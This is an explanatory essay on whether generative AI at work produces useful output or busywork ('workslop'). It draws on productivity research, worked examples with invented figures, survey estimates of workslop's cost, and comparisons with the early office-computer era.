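# Does generative AI add to useful work or to busywork? The evidence and the parallel with early office computers

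## What is the disagreement about?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Office workers took it up quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and a report that once took an afternoon to draft can now take a few minutes. People disagree about whether the extra material is useful. Critics say that much of it helps nobody and leaves colleagues to read, check or redo it. Others say that AI already lets firms deliver more, or will once they reorganise their work. Managers and economists had a similar argument about office computers from the 1960s to the 1990s.

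### One memo, four measures

Tom Fishburne's cartoon *AI Written, AI Read* (2023), drawn a few months after ChatGPT appeared, illustrates the critics' complaint. A man uses AI to turn a single bullet point into a long email that he can pretend he wrote. A woman then uses AI to turn the email into a single bullet point, so that she can pretend she read it. A blog post, *The AI Heat Pump* (2025), compares this expanding and shrinking of text to the cycle inside a refrigerator. It traces the habit to a convention older than AI, which is that people in many situations expect a lot of text or take length as a good sign.

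An office version, with invented figures, shows what has gone wrong. A department head has a two-page memo recommending a new supplier, spends half an hour getting AI to expand it to ten pages so that it looks more thorough, and sends the result to six colleagues. Each asks AI for a summary, gets back roughly the original two pages, and checks that nothing important is missing. This takes each colleague twenty minutes, while reading the original would have taken five.

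The ten-page document is five times as long as the original memo. How much time the department head saved depends on the alternative. Writing ten pages without AI might have taken six hours, five and a half more than the department head spent. But the two-page memo was already written, and sending it as it was would have saved the remaining half hour.

Useful production is output that a customer or a later step in the work would be worse off without. The two pages count as useful production because the choice of supplier depends on them. The other eight don't, because all six colleagues worked from a summary that left those pages out.

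Labour productivity is the value of goods and services produced per hour worked. The firm sells what it would have sold anyway, but it has used two more hours of staff time (half an hour from the author and a quarter of an hour from each reader). Its labour productivity has therefore fallen, though too little for anyone to notice. In the same week, the page count rose and the author could truthfully report a large saving.

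Small changes to the story would change the conclusion. If the extra pages had held a price comparison that the purchasing team needed, they would have been useful production, and the half hour would have been well spent. Or the department head might have used AI to write the original two pages in ten minutes instead of an hour. That would save fifty minutes, but the firm's labour productivity would rise only if the department head spent them on something useful, rather than on another memo that nobody needs, or worked fewer hours.

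### Busywork and low-value output

Low-value output is documents, code or messages that are worth less than the time people spend making, reading and checking them. Busywork is the activity of making and handling such output, which takes working time and looks like work but adds little or no useful production. In the example, the eight surplus pages are low-value output, and both the padding and the summarising are busywork.

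Neither term implies that the writing is bad. The ten pages could be accurate and fluent. "Workslop", coined in 2025, is narrower and means AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. Fortune (2025) reported that managers who had received workslop told researchers they had redone an employee's project or sent it back.

Even good output takes time and attention to check that it is right and usable. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, treats this checking as the central issue in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). For Frey, the net gain from AI is the time it saves in producing a draft minus the time people spend making sure they can trust it. The result can be negative. It can also look positive to the draft's writer but negative to the firm if somebody else does the checking.

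Busywork existed before AI, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, thinks AI magnifies this old problem more than it creates a new one. In *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, he uses "pseudo-productivity" for what others call workplace theatre, in which employees make a show of working for bosses and colleagues. The memo fits this view. If the department head's superiors reward reports that look thorough, the department head has good reason to pad them, and will pad them more when AI makes it easier.

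### Why office work is hard to measure

A steel mill can weigh its output and look up the price, but most office documents have no price because firms do not sell them. Their value depends on how people use them in later work, so nobody can judge it from the document alone. A sales forecast may be worth millions if it keeps a factory from making goods it cannot sell, but the same forecast is worth nothing if nobody reads it.

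Since value is hard to see, people tend to count activity. In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, Counts (2026) uses activity records from Microsoft's office programs to study how workers change their habits after taking up AI. The study sorts their actions into "communication" and "productivity", with creating content in Word under productivity. Such records are good evidence of what people do, but someone who drafts and revises ten needless pages will score higher than someone who stops at two.

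Disagreement over what counts as productivity predates generative AI. In the early 1990s, the US National Research Council convened a panel to work out why office technology seemed to help individuals more than organisations. According to the Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994), the panel argued at length over what "productivity" meant and never agreed. Some members wanted the economists' ratio of outputs to inputs, while others thought the word was meaningless unless it also covered quality and effectiveness. In *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, a chapter of the same volume, the sociologist Paul Attewell (1994) chose the ratio, defined as goods produced or total sales divided by labour, capital and raw materials. He also relayed the economist Stephen Roach's complaint that executives were "rolling the dice" on computers because their firms' internal measures could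 not show whether the spending paid off.

Prices, where they exist, can also be a misleading measure of value. Serdar Ozkan, an economist who has studied what companies say about AI on their earnings calls, told Fortune (2026) that some things will probably become less valuable as AI makes them more abundant. A marketing animation that was expensive two years ago may now cost very little, although the customer gets the same animation. Unless statisticians fully correct for the fall in price, their figures miss a real gain. Sales figures can therefore hide some of what AI does, while activity counts make it look more useful than it is.

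### "We end up busier than before"

In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, an essay for the *Financial Times*, Tim Harford (2026) argues that AI will repeat the history of earlier office tools. He starts from interviews with and observation of technology workers, and asks whether other people should expect the same rush of activity.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether AI will lead people to work more or less. Harford imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. The programmer might take the afternoon off because a short day now brings in enough money (the income effect), or work longer because every hour now earns more (the substitution effect). Competition pushes towards the longer day. Programmers with good AI tools may be in the same position as a few alchemists who have learned to make gold, who should make all they can before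 others copy the method and the price collapses. Employees who expect most of their colleagues to lose their jobs also have a reason to produce more code than anyone else, even if nobody needs it.

The essay's historical examples are slides, email and the photocopier. Graphic designers used to make visual aids for special occasions; after PowerPoint, highly paid professionals made their own, badly. Email made messages so easy to send that people sent more of them, many of little value, and at all hours. The library photocopier let students copy articles quickly, but they could not read or think any faster. Harford argues that in each case a narrow measure of productivity rose sharply while the real task suffered and busywork accumulated.

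Newport's *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* describes the same sequence more generally. A new tool is supposed to speed up the annoying parts of a job, and people look forward to more time for concentrated work and leisure, but then "we end up busier than before" with no more high-value output. Newport has seen this happen with office computers, email, mobile devices and video calls, and fears it will happen with AI. Email replaced clumsier faxes and voicemails, but once messages took almost no effort to send, workers filled their days with replies. Chatbots may likewise lead workers to fill their days with small, self-contained tasks, such as drafting one more memo or trying one more version of a slide.

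Newport's *Beware of Productivity Paradoxes* discusses the personal computer, which seemed like a "slam dunk" because of its spreadsheets, word processors and databases. But in a 1991 newspaper article the essay cites, an economist described white-collar productivity as stagnant despite heavy spending on computers, and a later estimate found that computers had added only slightly to the growth of business output. Newport concludes that few people would want to give up their PCs, but that the machines never raised output as plainly as the steam engine or the power loom had, and that firms took a long time to fit them into their work.

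Neither writer thinks AI is useless, and Harford says so. He points to professions such as pharmacy and veterinary medicine, where the jobs and their computer systems let one practitioner hand over to another and go home. AI could help with such handovers if someone built it for that purpose. The argument's weakness is that it relies on examples chosen for their disappointing side. Email also replaced many letters and phone calls, and a list of irritations cannot show whether the overall effect was a loss.

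### Useful production is already rising

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, announced in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". His argument, as Ma reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026), starts from revised official US figures, which showed that employers had added far fewer jobs in 2025 than first counted. The economy had kept growing with almost the same number of workers, so output per worker had risen. Brynjolfsson also described a small group of heavy users who hand whole chains of tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and finish in hours what used to take weeks. He added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

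The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the research, comes to a similar view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. He distinguishes "micro" evidence about particular tasks and jobs from "macro" evidence about whole industries and economies. He regards the gains on tasks as real, and by March 2026 he thought they were beginning to show in the national figures. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had doubted this but came to agree with Brynjolfsson.

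In July 2026, Furman said that AI had helped productivity growth but was not its main cause, as 冯 reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Other economists read the same national figures differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the US Federal Reserve Board, attributes the recent pickup mainly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. A rise in output per worker does not by itself show what caused it, which is a difficulty for Brynjolfsson's argument.

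### Gains that wait for reorganisation

Another group expects large gains but is not surprised if they are still hard to find. Mary Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, writes in *The AI Moment?*, "Transformations take time." Researchers at the same bank compared the present with the mid-1990s, when firms were spending heavily on computers and networks but nobody could yet be sure that a boom had begun. According to Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, they suggest that a productivity boom may be under way now and that people will recognise it only afterwards.

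This reasoning rests on the productivity J-curve, an idea Brynjolfsson developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a major technology must also invest in training, reorganisation and new processes to benefit from it. The statistics count the hours staff spend on these things as work, but don't count the improved organisation they are building as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises once the new arrangements are in use. Furman sorts firms along the curve. Some are paying people to experiment with AI and have nothing extra to sell yet, most have not adopted it seriously, and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

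Brynjolfsson thus belongs to both camps. He thinks the gains come after a delay, and that in the United States they have now arrived. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is less sure. Ma quotes him as saying that AI may or may not have a J-curve. His caution is reasonable, because the theory predicts the same thing during the dip as Harford and Newport do, which is a lot of effort with little to show for it.

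### The comparison with computers, and a fair test

Early office computers are the usual comparison because their promised benefits barely showed up in the statistics. Attewell records that vendors told firms they would need fewer workers to do the same amount of work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Some computers printed reports so detailed that managers had too much information, according to Rogelberg in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (2026). Spreadsheets are a more encouraging example. In *snobby about excel*, Dan Davies (2026) describes them as the model of a "killer app", a program so useful that people will buy equipment and change how they work to have it, and says they let employees build their own calculations without waiting for the IT department.

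A fair test has to count the hours of everyone who reads, checks or repairs the AI's output, including evening hours, as well as those of the person who used it. The psychologist Robert Pritchard (1994), in *Decomposing the Productivity Linkages Paradox*, asked how improvements at one level can seem to disappear when performance is measured at a broader one. The department head's saving disappears this way once the colleagues' time is counted. The test must also compare the hours with what would have happened without AI, and include a result that somebody outside the task values, such as a customer's problem solved or a program that still works months later. National statistics cover all of this but cannot easily isolate the effect of AI. A worker's own estimate of time saved is specific to AI but leaves out everybody else.

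A test that ends after a few months could also mistake the dip of a J-curve for failure. Waiting longer is not enough by itself, because someone who believes in delayed gains can always ask for another year. It would be better to compare firms that have the same software, some of which have retrained their staff and changed their procedures while others have not. If the J-curve is the right explanation, the reorganised firms should eventually deliver more per hour than the rest. If AI is repeating the history of email, even the reorganised firms should have more drafts and messages than before but about the same amount to sell.

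## How can faster individual work leave an organisation no more productive?

The padded memo shows how colleagues can lose the time that one worker saves, so that the firm's customers see no benefit. The saving can also disappear in at least three other ways: people may write more because writing takes less effort, finished drafts may pile up in front of a slow step, or rivals may use the extra output to compete for the same prize. The worked examples that follow use invented numbers.

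### Readers lose what the writer saves

Suppose AI saves the writer of a report 100 minutes, but the result is longer and less reliable than the writer's own version would have been, so each reader spends an extra 15 minutes on it. The net saving is:

time the writer saves − (number of readers × extra minutes for each)

If a writer saves 100 minutes on a file but each reader spends an extra 15 minutes on it, the firm gains 10 minutes with six readers (100 − 90) and loses 5 with seven (100 − 105). The writer saves the same amount of time either way and may never learn how many people opened the file. Attewell pointed out the same imbalance in email, where a sender can copy in several colleagues with almost no effort and each of them then has to read the message.

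The formula leaves out the value of the report. If the AI version includes a comparison that saves the firm an hour's work later, the loss with seven readers becomes a gain of 55 minutes. If it omits a fact that somebody then spends half an hour finding, the gain with six readers becomes a loss of 20 minutes. Only the difference between the two versions matters here, because the firm would have had a report anyway. A report that nobody would have written without AI saves no writing time, so its value must make up for all the time spent writing and reading it.

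So far the readers have spent the extra minutes, but busy readers may not have the time. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models this case using academic papers. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or take the time to check it. Checking is mainly worthwhile when an author has a middling reputation, since readers expect little from the worst authors and few mistakes from the best. When papers take less effort to write, more are written, but readers can still check only the same number. If readers in a field can check 100 papers a year, they can check half of what is written when authors write 200 and a tenth when they write 1,000.

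As checking becomes scarcer, readers ignore more of the unknown authors and trust more of the established ones. In the extreme case, where writing takes no effort, they judge by reputation alone. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, they believe any author with at least a two-in-three chance of being right and ignore everyone else. In an office, this would mean approving a well-known manager's reports and discarding a newcomer's, both without reading them.

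One AI summary can replace reading any number of documents, but Kuhle finds that this works only if enough of the documents are independent. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, while the rest all copy the same AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are 80% of the careful ones. These form a majority only if careful papers make up more than 62.5% of the total, so a summary that reports the majority view is wrong once more than 37.5% of the papers are copied.

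The problem reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. In Kuhle's model, readers then resume checking established authors and reading unknown ones. In the office example, a tool that cut the extra reading time from 15 minutes to 5 would let twenty people read the report before their extra time used up the writer's saving. If the AI version is clearer than what the writer would have produced alone, each additional reader adds to the gain.

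### Cheaper documents lead to more documents

Even if no single document takes longer to read, people may produce more of them. If writing each document takes a fraction *k* of the time it used to, and the number of documents is multiplied by *k* to the power −*e*, then total writing time is multiplied by *k* to the power (1 − *e*). The exponent *e* is an elasticity, which measures how strongly the number of documents responds to the time each one takes to write.

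If AI halves the time per document (*k* = 0.5) and *e* is 1.2, volume rises to 2.3 times its previous level and total time rises by about 15%. Someone who used to write ten one-hour reports a week would now write 23 half-hour reports, which take eleven and a half hours. With an *e* of 0.8, the same person would write about 17 reports in under nine hours. If *e* is exactly 1, the extra volume takes up all the time saved.

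Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, uses the same reasoning to explain why industries that automated often hired more people. In US cotton textiles, output per worker rose almost 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Bessen draws on an idea from Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French economist, that people value different uses of a good differently. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Once buyers have most of what they want, further price cuts add little to sales. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982.

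Customers chose to pay for the extra cloth, so it was not busywork. Extra documents are likewise waste only if they are worth less than the time spent on them. The 13 additional reports in the example take six and a half hours to write. If three people each spend ten minutes reading every report, the total doubles to 13 hours, so the reports are worthwhile if they save the firm more than an hour each on average.

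A person buying curtains pays for the cloth and won't buy any that is worth less than its price, but someone writing reports can decide how many to produce without having to spend time reading them. Attewell found a similar problem with office computers, whose users rarely paid the full cost of processing time and technical support. People wrote more drafts with word processors and made more drawings with design software before settling on a design. In the computerised tasks Attewell surveyed, managers reported that output per worker had risen by 78% and the volume of work by 76%, which corresponds to an *e* of just under 1.

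AI seems to have a similar effect on programmers. LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity* describes a study of more than 187,000 software developers by Frank Nagle of MIT and colleagues. Among developers given free early access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, core work such as writing code rose by 12% as a share of their tasks. Nagle's explanation was that developers do more of this work because AI has made it easier. These figures describe how developers divided their work, so they cannot show whether the additional code was useful.

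Some of the extra material people produce with AI may well be useful. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that much material has gone unmade because too few people wanted it to justify the expense. They are writing mainly about culture, but an office might likewise lack a guide to a machine that only four employees use. If AI makes the guide cheap enough to write, the extra document is a real gain. Kommers and colleagues also recognise that employees can use AI to produce "banal deliverables" that they don't believe matter.

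### Work piles up before the slow step

The Copilot users devoted less of their activity to some tasks, including reviewing changes that other people had proposed. Writing more code and reviewing less is a problem if code must be reviewed before it goes into use.

Suppose a process takes ten hours, three of them spent drafting. If AI makes drafting three times faster, the whole process takes eight hours, which is only 1.25 times faster (10 ÷ 8). Even instant drafting would leave seven hours of other work, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If drafting had taken nine of the ten hours, the same AI would have made the whole process 2.5 times faster.

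The result can be worse when different people do different steps. Suppose a legal department drafts ten contracts a week and its one senior lawyer approves ten. AI raises drafting to thirty, but the lawyer can still approve only ten. Because approval is the bottleneck, the department completes no more contracts than before, and after four weeks it has 80 drafts waiting.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to entire economies, calling the slow steps "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, partly because a person still has to decide which calculation to run. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Unlimited free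 software would help, but everything else would still be scarce. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. Jones thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The order of the steps matters as well as their number. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Three AI steps require one handover back to a person if they are consecutive, but up to three if they are scattered through the process. Giving AI a step that a person would do better can therefore be worthwhile if that step sits in the middle of a chain. They also find that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they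 already use it for the steps on either side.

Faster drafting can even make cases wait longer. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team whose members must review AI drafts and later repair any errors they missed. Suppose the team handles one case at a time and takes exactly 60 minutes on each by hand. With AI, it reviews each draft for 20 minutes, but one case in ten contains a missed mistake that takes five hours to fix. The average time spent on a case falls to 50 minutes. But if cases arrive at random, one every 100 minutes on average, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of 45 minutes by hand and 106 minutes with AI, because each long repair delays every case behind it.

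This team spends less time per case, so by the usual measure its productivity has risen, but its customers wait longer. When the team is close to overload, AI shortens the wait instead. If a case arrives every 62 minutes, customers wait 15 hours when the team works by hand and a little over seven when it uses AI. The ten minutes saved on an average case then reduce the wait by more than the occasional long repair adds to it.

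AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing and repairing its output takes less human time than doing the job by hand. If each review took 35 minutes instead of 20, the average would rise to 65 minutes and the backlog would get worse. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that overloaded reviewers have good reason to let more drafts through unchecked, since every minute of checking delays the other cases. Some of the errors they miss then create more work for the team.

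Bottlenecks matter less when the people AI has relieved can help with the slow step. The economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can think harder about strategy. He calls this the "focus mechanism" in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. It comes from a model in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others.

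Suppose the lawyer's service is worth the hours spent on documents multiplied by the hours spent on advice. Five hours on each gives a value of 25. If AI does the documents as well as the lawyer did in five hours, and the lawyer spends all ten hours on advice, the value rises to 50. Advice probably doesn't improve in proportion to the hours spent on it, which would make 50 too high, but some gain is plausible. In the contract example, though, the drafters could relieve the senior lawyer only if they were qualified to approve contracts themselves.

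### Everyone writes more for the same prize

Some work benefits a firm only if it beats a competitor's. Suppose five firms bid for one contract, each spending 40 hours on a 20-page bid, and AI halves the time per page. If they all kept to 20 pages, they would save 100 hours in total. But if each firm thinks a longer bid looks more convincing, all five may write 40 pages. Each would then spend 40 hours, as before, with the same one-in-five chance of winning, and the buyer would have to read 200 pages instead of 100.

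*Search Contests* (2026) models this race theoretically. Players pay for each attempt at an entry, can make as many attempts as they like, and compete for a fixed prize for the best entry. In equilibrium, their total spending equals the prize and each player's expected gain is zero. If the prize were £100,000 and each attempt cost £1,000, players would make about 100 attempts in total. If AI cut the price of an attempt to £500, they would make about 200 and be no better off.

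Companies can compete for customers in the same way. Attewell's example is American Hospital Supply, which put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments. Its annual sales grew from $915 million in 1974 to about $3.4 billion in 1984, and its market share rose sharply, but operating expenses stayed at 25% of sales, so the company had not become more efficient. Hospitals did get faster ordering, but that benefit would not appear in the supplier's cost ratios.

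The best recent evidence on AI comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online work, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the average proposal grew from 89 words to 111. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, so the average application had less than half its former chance of success.

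The average time an applicant spent on each job, from opening the advertisement to applying, fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 afterwards. Multiplying by the number of applications suggests that the combined time spent by all applicants for a job rose from about 43 minutes to 68. The number of words the employer received rose from about 2,600 to 6,900. These totals are rough because Galdin and Silbert had usable timings for only some applications. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show that AI caused the whole increase.

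The earlier letters had helped employers choose, because abler workers found it easier to write a tailored letter and so put more effort into it. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. That advantage later shrank sharply. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing.

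Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some members a tool that wrote cover letters for them. They found weak evidence that access to the tool improved a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer, but no change in total hiring or wages across the market. The link between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories, which are harder to fake. That shift could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

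Research funding works the same way when the budget is fixed. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a "dramatic surge" in proposals that people have linked to AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals from two large US universities. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. At the National Science Foundation, there was no significant relationship between AI involvement and funding. Even if AI caused the NIH advantage, it would mostly have moved money from one applicant to another unless it also improved the research.

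Extra effort in a contest is productive when the prize can grow or the entries are useful in themselves. Drug companies compete to screen compounds, but a better compound is worth more to patients, and more than one company can profit. A bidder that uses AI to find a cheaper way to build a bridge gives the buyer something useful, which 20 more pages of assurances would not. Better applications could help employers hire more suitable people, but on Freelancer.com the application letters became less informative.

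### Why people keep producing more

In all four situations, the person producing the extra material can gain from it even when the organisation or the market does not. The report writer with seven readers saves 100 minutes while the firm loses 5. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when what is rational for an employee is not rational for the employer. Attewell thought office computers made this problem worse, because people feel their own effort directly but hardly notice the burden they place on colleagues through a database or an email. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) describes a similar problem on content platforms, where each producer ignores the extra searching its material causes everyone else.

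Employers can strengthen the incentive. In Kuhle's model, authors receive a private benefit for every paper, whether or not anyone reads it, much as academics do when hiring committees count publications. An office that judges staff by the number of reports they finish gives them the same reason to keep writing. A target for how often employees use AI could be worse, since employees could meet it by using AI to expand a memo and then summarise it. Gans adds that promotion incentives and pressure from managers can lengthen the working day even when AI speeds up the tasks.

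The incentive is much weaker when the extra work comes back to the person who caused it. A freelance programmer who has to repair faulty code without extra pay has good reason to check the code before delivering it. Inside a firm, a manager could get some of the same effect by making the team that drafts a contract responsible for its approval, and by judging that team on contracts completed.

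## How common is low-value AI output at work, and what does it cost?

Many employees have reason to pass weak AI output on to colleagues. The best-known estimate of what this costs comes from BetterUp Labs, part of the US coaching company BetterUp, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Their researchers, who coined the word "workslop" for such output, put the cost at more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

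### What the workslop survey found

In August and September 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. They described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*. The published definition describes it as content that "masquerades as good work", as quoted in 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. Respondents estimated how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the past month fitted the description and how long they had spent dealing with it. They also said who had sent it.

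About 40% of workers had received some workslop, or low-value AI output. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that about 15% of workplace content fitted that description. The headline of UNLEASH's *40% of AI-generated content is 'workslop'* (2025) wrongly presents the share of workers as a share of content.

Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each incident. The researchers used the recipients' reported salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month. Built In's *What is workslop* reports that 40% of workslop passed between colleagues, 18% went up to managers and 16% came down from managers and executives. Some also came from outside the firm. Health-care workers complained that patients sent them long AI-written diagnoses based on fitness-tracker data.

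Workslop changed what people thought of the sender. The Decoder's *AI generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale* reports that 53% of respondents were annoyed by it, 38% confused and 22% offended. About half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable than before, 42% trusted the sender less, and a third wanted to work with that person less often. The $186 figure leaves out any later effect of this lost trust. For example, if a manager starts checking everything an analyst sends, including figures worked out without AI, nobody would think to report the extra time as workslop.

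Many respondents also sent workslop themselves. Axios reports that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. In *Workslop* (2026), a preprint by Alex Liebscher, Jeffrey Hancock and others from the same team, 52.7% of desk workers said they had sent "some amount". A single careless email counts as "some amount", so the wording of the question may explain much of the gap.

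The preprint found that people sent more workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say in how they used it, did not feel safe speaking up at work, or worked for an organisation that encouraged AI use. According to Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'*, the researchers blame organisational pressure more than individual laziness. A one-time survey can't prove that pressure is the cause, but this explanation fits the earlier argument that targets for AI use reward needless output.

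### Testing the $9 million estimate

ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the more exact share of recipients, 41%, which makes it possible to rebuild the headline figure:

10,000 employees × 41% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $9.15 million

The calculation works only if $186 is the monthly cost for each employee who receives workslop. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* calls this the cost "per employee", but applying it to all 10,000 employees would give a total of $22 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $76 each a month.

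The $186 figure also implies more than one incident a month. A single incident of one hour and 56 minutes would cost that much only if the recipient earned about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year. At $50 an hour, $186 covers 3.7 hours, or about two incidents. In the preprint's survey of 962 US desk workers, the 38% who had received workslop spent a similar amount of time on it, an average of 3.4 hours a month.

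These hours are a small part of the working month. If 38% of staff lose 3.4 hours each, the average over all staff is 1.3 hours, less than 1% of a full-time month. Similarly, if each of the 10,000 employees cost the company $100,000 a year, $9.15 million would be about 0.9% of its wage bill. AI would make up for the lost time if it saved the average employee just 18 minutes a week. The survey measured the readers' side of the reader-cost formula but not whatever the writers saved, so it cannot show whether firms lost or gained overall.

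Poor work by humans also takes time to fix. Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, argues that the cost of workslop depends on what colleagues would have sent without AI. He thinks people who send AI slop would probably have sent slop anyway, and that the AI version might even be better. If recipients would have spent 2.4 hours a month fixing the same colleagues' unaided work, AI would be responsible for only one of the 3.4 hours, and the $9.15 million would shrink to about $2.7 million. He also objects that the survey asked about bad work people had noticed but not about good work that had helped them.

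Hancock says in Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* that ordinary sloppy work still takes a little effort, whereas workslop takes none, so people can produce far more of it. His prediction about volume is plausible, but testing it would require a comparable figure from before AI.

Later surveys do not show whether workslop is becoming more common. By March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford had questioned nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain, and BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop. That is a little above the US figure, but it comes from a different country, so comparing the two does not reveal a change over time.

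Recipients may also misjudge whether AI wrote a document. Some will blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing, and others will miss AI text that the sender has tidied up. They also had to recall how long they spent on each incident. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The estimate leaves out mistakes that nobody caught, which could be the largest cost.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises its coaching platform on the same page as the $9 million figure, as a way to turn AI spending into "real performance gains". That does not make the survey wrong, and Stanford researchers helped run it, but the cost estimate is best read as a rough figure for the time recipients believe they lose.

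### Work that moves to a colleague

A study at Microsoft shows in more detail what recipients object to. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of the company's employees, then invited 20,000 to take a survey in July and August 2026. They received 2,146 responses and kept 1,534 after removing incomplete or careless ones. Most of the remaining respondents used AI several times a day.

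The survey ended with an optional question about good and bad practice when co-workers use AI on work they send to the respondent. The researchers could classify 991 of the answers. Two researchers approved a list of themes, three AI models sorted the answers, and a theme counted only if at least two models agreed on it. In 187 answers, or 18.9%, respondents described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. Recipients had to verify claims, cut excess text or redo the work. Some senders had answered a colleague's question by passing on a chatbot's reply, which the colleague could have obtained alone.

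The 18.9% is not the share of Microsoft's staff who had received such work, because the question asked for opinions about good practice. People who had received bad work may not have mentioned it, and others may have criticized a practice they had never encountered. The 187 people were also only 12% of all valid respondents. Those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, and one technology company cannot represent offices in general. The answers do show that the complaint is familiar in a company that makes AI tools and whose staff use them heavily.

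Several answers resemble the padded memo. One interviewee asked AI for a summary and got "a totally new 9-page document". A survey respondent wrote a document, and a colleague summarised it with AI and then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct. This saved the colleague from reading the original but gave the respondent an extra text to read. Jonathan Grudin, whom Choudhuri and colleagues cite, described the same imbalance in group software in 1994, much as Attewell did for email.

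### Effort that readers cannot see

Readers who know how carefully a colleague worked can decide how much to check. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) argues that AI hides this information. The paper analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 in creative jobs and 125 scientists. The AI company Anthropic recruited them through online platforms for paid tasks, and its chatbot Claude interviewed each for 10 to 15 minutes.

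Van Nuenen and colleagues looked for five things that AI can hide from an audience: whether the words are in the sender's own voice, whether the sender can stand behind the content, how uncertain the sender was, how attentive they were and how much effort they put in. The first two concern identity. Another AI model classified the transcripts. Two people classified a sample of 50 for comparison, and each agreed with the model on about 85% of judgments about whether each theme appeared and how clearly.

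Interviewees resisted concealing their voice and content far more often than their uncertainty, attention and effort. For voice and content, the researchers counted 344 cases in which people resisted concealment and 464 in which they created or allowed it. For uncertainty, attention and effort, they counted only 50 cases of resistance and 822 of concealment. One reason may be that readers can spot a stock phrase or an invented source, but can't tell from a finished memo what thinking its author skipped.

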